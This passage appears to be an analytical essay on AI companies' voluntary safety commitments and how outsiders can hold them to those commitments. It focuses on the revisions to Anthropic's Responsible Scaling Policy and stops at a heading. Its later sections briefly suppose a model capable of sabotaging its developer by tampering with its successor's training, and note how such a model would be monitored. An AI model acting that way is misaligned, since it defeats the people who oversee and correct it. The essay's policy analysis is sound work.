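# Holding AI developers that promise safety to their own commitments

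## What AI developers have promised about safety

AI developers' safety commitments are public promises to do certain things, or to refrain from them, so that their systems do not cause serious harm. Companies began publishing these commitments in large numbers in 2023, mostly without any legal requirement to do so. Some have promised much more than others, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has probably promised the most. Its critics argue that it therefore deserves harsher treatment than its rivals when it falls short, while its defenders answer that this would punish a company for making promises at all.

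### Frontier developers and safety-branded developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best in existence. A safety-branded developer is an AI company that presents care about safety as part of its identity and as a reason to trust it. Anthropic is the clearest case. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and other former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Amodei had left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that industry insiders and elected officials have long seen the company as leaning towards caution. Its critics agree that it brands itself this way but dispute that its conduct matches. Academics and technologists signed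 *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the company, in November 2026. It opens by complaining that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have asked for trust on the ground that they are committed to safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a charter in 2018 that said its primary duty was to humanity. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its mission as building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Safety is a smaller part of both companies' public image than of Anthropic's, and Google in particular sells many other things.

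### Kinds of statement, from firmest to loosest

A statement is firmer when it is specific enough to be kept or broken, when the company issues it as policy, and when the company can change it only publicly. The ranking below is rough because one document can contain both firm and loose promises.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which first took effect in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has put adequate safeguards in place. Few companies have made a stronger written commitment. Anthropic also keeps a public list of the policy's versions with the reasons for each change, and has a channel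 through which employees can report violations (Anthropic, 2026).

That list also shows how often the promise changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version of the policy and the fifth since February 2026. Version 3.0, the first of those five, was a complete rewrite that dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause on its own if safeguards were lacking. Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0.

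The rewrite also introduced public goals, a looser kind of promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives one example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It said it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and in October it reported that it had finished early. If it had missed the deadline, observers could have called that a failure but could hardly have accused the company of breaking a promise.

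Joint pledges to governments come next. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists them. The companies undertook:

- to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
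- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
- to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

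These commitments differ a great deal in strength. A company plainly breaks one if it releases a significant new model without a report, but it is hard to see what would count as failing to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet on the market, so a company somewhat behind the leaders had few obligations for its next release. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. There were no penalties or monitoring, and the Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that the companies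 had not settled who would audit them (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023).

The commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 go further. According to the text in the AGORA database, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it planned to stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

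The rest of the text softens that last clause, which on its own is as firm as anything in Anthropic's own policy. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk lies below them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly, and to withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

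Founding documents are even less specific. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Nobody has defined those two terms precisely enough for an outsider to tell when the promise applies. A charter like this describes a company's purpose to employees and donors, but it is mostly too general for anyone to check whether a particular decision complies with it.

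Executives' statements can be much more exact. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He also said that the company would try out a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help build the next one, and proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days as a broader rule. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the start of training moved from November to January. These statements contain more dates and numbers than many frameworks do, but a chief executive can withdraw them in a later essay without the version number and list of changes that accompany a revision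 of the RSP.

Private assurances are the loosest kind of commitment. After Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, people in the AI safety community recalled that the company's leaders had given them the impression that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. There is no agreed record of what the leaders said, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made a promise, described a plan or were misunderstood. The assurance may still have mattered a great deal to someone who took a job or invested because of it.

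### Who has promised what

Almost all large Western AI developers have made promises about safety. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists sixteen companies that signed safety commitments at the summit: nine from the United States, two from South Korea, two from the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025.

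The table sets Wang and colleagues' record of the White House signatories beside the original Seoul list and METR's count.

| Developer | White House commitments | Among the first sixteen at Seoul | Framework on METR's list, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
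| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | September 2023 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No |

Meta has signed both joint pledges, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed the stronger one. In September 2026, both also joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to NDTV Profit. Because neither Meta nor xAI has made safety the centre of its appeal, they are the two companies that people who object to criticism of Anthropic most naturally bring up.

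Meta and xAI differ from Anthropic in how much they have added of their own accord and in how they talk about safety. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, while Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025, after signing a pledge to do so. In the Seoul press release, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, described the company as "a safety-focused organization". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that safety and innovation had to go together and used much of his statement to praise open-source models and wide access to the technology.

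So the relevant difference between developers is how much they promised. Anyone who holds Anthropic to its promises can also hold Meta and xAI to theirs, though those companies made fewer, and in fairness a critic who never does so has to explain why.

### What "harsher treatment" can mean

Suppose two developers each release a model without finishing the same safety test, but only one had promised to finish it. People who think the promise should count against that developer may mean quite different things.

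People who want to hold AI developers to their safety promises may want journalists, regulators and researchers to spend more of their limited time scrutinizing companies that made those promises. They may think a company that promised safety deserves more blame than one that did the same thing without promising. Or they may want the company that promised to face heavier penalties, such as lost customers, resignations, fines or exclusion from government work.

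An argument for one kind of harsher treatment needs further steps before it supports another. A published promise may be a good reason for scrutiny simply because it gives an investigator something definite to check, even if the company turns out to have behaved better than its rivals. Someone can think a company that breaks a promise is more to blame than one that never made it, and still oppose a heavier penalty because they expect other companies to respond by promising nothing. A customer who paid extra because of the promise may deserve compensation whether or not anyone at the company acted in bad faith.

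### Two standards of judgement

The own-words standard judges a developer by what it said it would do. The blogger thezvi applied it to the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", though he thanked the company for admitting the change. The common standard judges every developer by the same measure of conduct or risk, whatever it said.

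In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. It had fallen short of its own commitment, while a company that had never set an interval could have tested nothing for a year without breaking one. A common standard would treat the year without tests as a much more serious failure than the three-day delay, which would count for very little.

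Judging a developer by its own commitments is easier than applying a common standard, because the developer has already said what to measure, though it can do well by promising little. A common standard avoids this problem but requires people to agree on what to measure, and they do not agree on this for catastrophic risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had failed to produce a consensus on how dangerous particular models are.

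Under a common standard, a promise by itself makes no difference to how a developer is judged. Anyone who wants harsher treatment for safety-branded developers must either defend the own-words standard or show that a promise affects something a common standard would also count, such as harm to people who relied on it. Joint pledges partly avoid this problem because every signatory has made the same promises. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored sixteen companies against a single list drawn from the White House commitments and found an average score of 53%.

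## How a public promise makes breaches measurable

Wang and colleagues' average of 53% for the White House signatories rests on 480 decisions, one for each of thirty requirements at each of sixteen companies. For each decision, they had to turn a phrase in a public document into a yes or a no. Anyone who claims that a developer broke its word has to make the same kind of decision, and can go wrong at several points.

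### From statement to verdict

An investigator starts by establishing the exact wording of the promise and the dates when it applied. This is fairly easy for a policy with numbered versions and harder for most other statements. Wang and colleagues complain that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep.

Even a policy with version numbers may not show the rule a company is actually using. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, published a list of requests titled *Asks for Anthropic*. One concerned the level of autonomous capability at which the RSP required stricter safeguards. He wrote that Anthropic had raised this level substantially and quietly, without officially updating the policy, though he added that he had not tried hard to find out what had happened. If he was right, an outsider comparing Anthropic's tests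 with the published text could have reached a different verdict from an employee comparing them with the working rule.

The next task is to extract a duty from the promise by stating who must do what, to which models and by when. The White House signatories committed to "protecting children", which could mean stopping their models from generating images of child sexual abuse or monitoring how young children use their chatbots. A company could do one of these well while neglecting the other.

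Promises without deadlines cause as much trouble as promises with vague verbs. The signatories also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their systems. According to *Asks for Anthropic*, Anthropic had not set up such a programme more than a year later and was the only frontier developer without one. Stein-Perlman afterwards marked the request as done, and Wang and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2024, gave Anthropic full marks for this commitment. The White House had said that the companies would act on their commitments immediately, but the passage on bounties sets no date, so its wording is consistent with saying either that Anthropic broke the promise for more than a year or that it took that long to keep it.

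Before looking at what a company did, the investigator should also decide what would count as keeping the promise. Otherwise the investigator can raise or lower the standard of proof to suit their opinion of the company. To decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for instance, Wang and colleagues checked whether its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They refined such criteria as disagreements came up during scoring, which probably made the criteria more workable but meant they were not fixed in advance. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

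Outsiders depend most on the company when gathering evidence. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required the signatories to publish anything. Companies sometimes stay silent for innocent reasons. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied to *Asks for Anthropic* that avoiding misleading statements while keeping confidences takes far more effort than people think, and that he routinely runs his public comments past several colleagues. Another commenter in the same discussion was uneasy about the position of critics. People had told this commenter many times that some decision of Anthropic's would look better to anyone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, and the commenter had no way to check.

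The investigator can then classify the result. At least five verdicts are possible:

- *Kept.* The company did what it promised, as Anthropic had done with its bounty programme by the end of 2024.
- *Broken.* The company violated the commitment while it was in force. Anthropic's round of tests that ran three days past its own limit is a small example.
- *Revised.* The company changed the commitment before doing what the old text forbade.
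- *Too vague.* Reasonable people could not agree on what would violate it.
- *Cannot be checked.* The duty is clear but the evidence is private. The White House signatories promised to limit access to model weights to employees whose jobs require it, and an outsider cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing about its security does this.

People who label promises only "kept" or "broken" will miscount the revised ones. Treating every revision as a breach ignores the terms on which the company made the promise, but if revisions count as compliance, a company can avoid ever failing by changing the text in time.

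### Accountability politics

Human rights campaigners used published promises this way long before AI companies made any. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called the tactic "accountability politics" in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of campaigners who work together across national borders. Once a government has publicly endorsed a principle, campaigners can collect information on what it does, compare this with what it said, and publicise the gap. A government embarrassed by the gap may try to close it.

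The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the standard example. The Soviet Union signed it along with 34 other states, largely to gain recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and the text also contained a passage on respect for human rights. The act was not a binding treaty, and activists could not take the Soviet government to court, but they could quote a document it had signed. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group in 1976 to document violations, and campaigners in the United States later founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch.

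The tactic works only on a target that cares what others think of it. Keck and Sikkink argue that the governments most open to this pressure are those that want to belong to a community of respectable states. Something similar seems to be true of AI developers. Stein-Perlman opened *Asks for Anthropic* by saying that he thought Anthropic was the best frontier developer on safety, and that he had written the list for Anthropic because it was the most likely to listen. He wrote that a list for any other developer would contain most of the same requests "plus lots more". The amount of criticism a developer attracts therefore depends partly on how responsive its critics expect it to be, so ranking developers by the number of complaints against them could easily get the order backwards.

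One weakness in the analogy with governments is that a developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, whereas the Soviet Union could not amend the Helsinki text without the other signatories. Joint pledges such as the White House commitments are closer to the Helsinki case.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of how companies had carried out the commitments. To score the thirty requirements, which they call indicators, they collected each company's policies, technical reports, blog posts and similar documents, then used an AI search tool to find material they had missed. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores through what they published.

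Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. This is a lot of disagreement for questions designed to have definite answers, and the researchers attributed much of it to the wording of the commitments.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 indicators. Anthropic followed with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, while Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic were only one indicator apart, so their order means little. Anthropic lost six points, three of them by scoring zero on the commitment to help with society's greatest challenges. On red-teaming, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk, only Anthropic and OpenAI got full marks.

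Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, a difference that would arise if Palantir, a data-analysis company, scored zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. Either figure would be the lowest average in the study. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4%, and the commitments on red-teaming and society's challenges both averaged about 35%.

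Companies did best, at 92.2%, on marking AI-generated sound and images. But many of them make no models that produce either, so they met the requirement without doing anything. The eight that do make such models averaged 83.9%.

These scores measure what companies have disclosed, and their actual conduct may be better or worse. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept the promise, so the company may have broken it or kept it without saying so. This matters most for the security of model weights, because publishing detailed descriptions of defences would help thieves. A point means that a company's own documents describe the practice, but nobody confirmed that the company follows it or that it is effective.

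Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done on each, and they recommend that other companies publish one too. Such a page makes a company easier to hold to account, and probably also makes points easier to find.

It is also unclear whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mean that a company promised to do what it was already doing.

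### The AI Safety Index

xAI and Mistral never signed the White House commitments, so the study gives them no score at all. A common standard can cover them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July, is the best-known attempt to apply one. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains that they knew best, against absolute standards of performance. The overall grade is the average across domains, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F nothing.

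The table sets these grades beside the White House scores.

| Developer | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Overall Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
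| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

None of the five companies that stayed out of the White House commitments scored above a D- in the Index. This is some evidence that promising and behaving well go together, but a developer can also raise its grade by promising more. Half of the ten indicators in the Index's information-sharing domain reward voluntary cooperation, which includes signing the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice. Another domain grades the companies' published safety frameworks.

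Results are mixed in the domains that do not grade promises. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute told reviewers to look at the tests that companies had carried out and ignore stated commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead. In the domain on current harms, which mainly covers performance on safety benchmarks and how well safeguards hold up, Anthropic received a B- and the other two a C. So Anthropic's lead does not come only from its promises, but it has no lead in testing for dangerous capabilities, which is an important part of what it promised.

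The Index shares a weakness with the White House study. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that it cannot assess, for example, the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, so two people with the same evidence could reasonably give different grades.

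The Index can still show that every company is doing badly. Its highest grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, was a D+.

The reviewers did consider some promises. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this criticism and gave the grades further down. Readers therefore first saw the company with the highest grade described as one of several that had backed away from their commitments. That description is fair within its limits, but it measures the company against its own words.

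### Trackers

An index published twice a year misses much of what happens between editions, which small groups of outsiders try to track. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, when companies made the Seoul commitments in 2024, people paid almost no attention to what existing safety frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Trackers make both easier to check by collecting the documents in one place and comparing them with a list.

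*Introducing AI Lab Watch* explains that Stein-Perlman, working alone and without funding, listed actions that frontier developers should take and evaluated several developers against that common standard. His site also has a page of the companies' own commitments, which he keeps separate from the scores. *AI companies commitments* argues that a developer that identifies a good action should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is taking it, partly because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through. When he launched a new version of the scorecard, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. A one-person project can also fall behind. The Future of Life Institute, which uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, gave September 2025 as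 the date of its latest update.

The Seoul Commitment Tracker, run by the watchdog non-profit The Midas Project, comes closer to the own-words standard because it grades each signatory's published policy against the promises companies made at Seoul. The group's press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious risks such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons. The grades mostly concern what the policies contain, because outsiders can read a policy more easily than they can watch a company apply it. A company whose staff ignored an excellent policy could therefore get a good grade until someone found out.

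### Reliability and safety

An example shows how far the two standards can differ. Suppose developer A makes ten promises and keeps seven, B makes two and keeps both, and C makes none. Assume also that each promise covers an equally useful safety practice, and that no developer does anything useful that it hasn't promised.

| Developer | Promises made | Kept | Broken | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
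| A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | No score |

Developer A has the most breaches, while B and C tie for the fewest, with none. B also kept the highest share of its promises, and C has no score on that measure because it made no promises. Yet A follows seven useful practices, while B follows two and C follows none.

A can also improve its record without becoming any safer. If it withdraws the three promises it is about to break, and properly announces this as a revision, it will have kept seven out of seven, and its share of promises kept rises from 70% to 100%. Conversely, if A makes an eleventh promise that it has a 60% chance of keeping, the expected number of useful practices rises from 7 to 7.6, but the expected share kept falls from 70% to about 69%.

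The assumptions favor A. Real promises are not equally important. If A kept seven promises to publish reports but failed on three about securing its model weights and testing for dangerous capabilities, B might well be the safer company. C might do a lot for safety that it never announced. To find out which company is safest, an investigator has to look at what each one does and how dangerous its models are, and so cannot avoid the arguments about what a common standard should count.

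The own-words standard measures reliability, or how far other people can count on a company to do what it says. A's three failures should worry a government deciding whether to accept a voluntary pledge in place of a law, and anyone thinking of working for A because of its safety policy. But B is perfectly reliable and does little, and C could build something very dangerous without ever breaking its word. The same difficulty affects any comparison between Anthropic and a company such as xAI. Anthropic has promised and published more, so investigators have more chances to catch it in a breach. A longer list of proven breaches would be weak evidence that Anthropic behaves worse than xAI, but a good reason to trust Anthropic's next promise less.

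## Anthropic's pause pledge and its revision

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew that promise. How far outsiders trust the company's next promise depends largely on what they make of this. Anthropic publishes the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so people mostly agree on what the texts contained, but they disagree about whether replacing one version with another breaks a promise.

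### The 2023 text

Anthropic organised version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Each level matches a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions a company should take before it trains or releases a model that has them. Anthropic put its own models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

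Under this scheme, Anthropic pledged to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models but could not take the precautions required for their level. "Scaling" covered any increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

To know when to pause, Anthropic would test for the next level's capabilities every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in technique. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still the equivalent of a sixfold increase in effective compute below the level that Anthropic considered dangerous. If a model became capable enough to trigger the warning just after one round of tests, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next round, which would leave a further 1.5-fold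 increase before it reached that level.

After a positive test, Anthropic's next step depended on how well prepared it was:

- If the next level's precautions were ready, the company would switch them on and carry on training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate.
- If the investigation showed that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
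- If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Other passages made the pledge look serious. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it refused to measure its models' risk against a baseline that included other companies' models, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

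Version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to change it. The board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up as an independent check on itself, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before the change took effect. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental. The only situation it described that might justify loosening the rules substantially was an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help in the defence. Anthropic would then consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. A careful reader in 2023 could therefore have known that the pledge could be amended and still have concluded that commercial competition would not be a good enough reason to weaken it.

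The policy had a small but visible effect in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing releases. He nevertheless ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than his staff had feared. Anthropic then released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful". This short delay does not show whether he would have accepted a pause of several months if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears.

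### Claude Opus 4 and the next safety level

In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to go out of date. It promised to define the level before it continued training any model that triggered the ASL-3 tests. It would describe the capabilities that made a model ASL-4 and develop tests to warn of them, so it would always know which capabilities should make it stop next.

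When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, it had kept only part of the promise. The policy in force described in general terms the capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3, and Anthropic announced that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards either.

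When a journalist asked about the gap, Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The change was a revision rather than a breach, because the company had replaced the promise about seven months before it released Opus 4. But it gave poor notice. Its main list of changes did not mention dropping the promise, so readers had to find this in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

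Anthropic could also point out that it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without establishing that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. That would be a weak defence under the old text, which required the company to define ASL-4 as soon as a model triggered the early-warning tests.

Anthropic made a second change eight days before it announced the new protections. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt pointed out that the company had narrowed its security requirement for ASL-3 models so that it no longer covered theft of the weights by an employee with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get this access, and he objected that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work.

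Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, later wrote that people had interpreted the security standard differently. Some thought it required protection against technically sophisticated staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The amendment may therefore have settled an ambiguity in favour of the easier reading, but it was still a revision. Because Anthropic made it in time, nobody can show that the company missed its own standard. The claim that Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard for Opus 4 refers to the standard as amended the week before.

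### What version 3.0 changed

Between 2023 and 2026 Anthropic gave itself more and more room to proceed when its safeguards were not ready. The table compares the 2023 text, the relevant clause of version 2 as quoted by thezvi, and Williams and Freund's account of version 3.0.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2, from October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | No promise to pause |
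| How rivals' behaviour matters | Rules may loosen in an extreme emergency | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones | Stronger safeguards follow only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| What Anthropic must do if it proceeds | Consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation | Publish its assessment of the risk and its reasons for proceeding |

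The October 2024 revision was larger than most people noticed at the time. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. A year later it accepted that argument, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. Williams and Freund note that it put this escape clause in a footnote. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment, as did version 2.2.

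Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only after a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, but thezvi points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help experts design an unfamiliar biological weapon, and Anthropic cannot yet protect the weights from foreign spies. Version 1.0 would have required it to stop training until it had defined and installed the next level's security, whereas version 3.0 lets it go ahead if it publishes a report assessing the risk and explains its decision. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that rivals pose a similar risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

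The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are fairly modest. It will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. If a model becomes capable of seriously sabotaging the company's work, for example by manipulating how its successors are trained, Anthropic will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

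The industry list contains the more demanding measures, including some that Anthropic had promised to take alone. One is protecting model weights from theft by states, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation. Another is a "strong argument" that a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

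Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for AI research, which applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new text. This last change is harder to defend than the others because Anthropic gave no reason that critics could assess.

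In return, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap contains public goals that the company grades itself on. The Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are overall and identify gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. They cover internal-only models if Anthropic judges that these pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

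### The Frontier Compliance Framework

California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic meets these requirements through documents other than the RSP, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls the RSP voluntary. Publishing the new framework did not breach or revise the RSP. But Anthropic can now weaken the commitments it has chosen to make beyond the law without changing the documents it uses to comply with the law.

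This division matters most for models that a company uses internally. Such a model can be dangerous before any customer has access to it, for example if a thief copies it or if it tampers with the training of its successor. Williams and Freund think the information in Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California expects in its quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. But Anthropic decides for itself which internal models are risky enough for a Risk Report to cover. If its compliance framework requires less than the RSP on internal use, the stronger protection is in the RSP, which the company can withdraw more easily. Scripps News reported that in November 2026 Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments that cover internal models, which suggests he did not think the existing rules were strong enough.

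### The case for the rewrite

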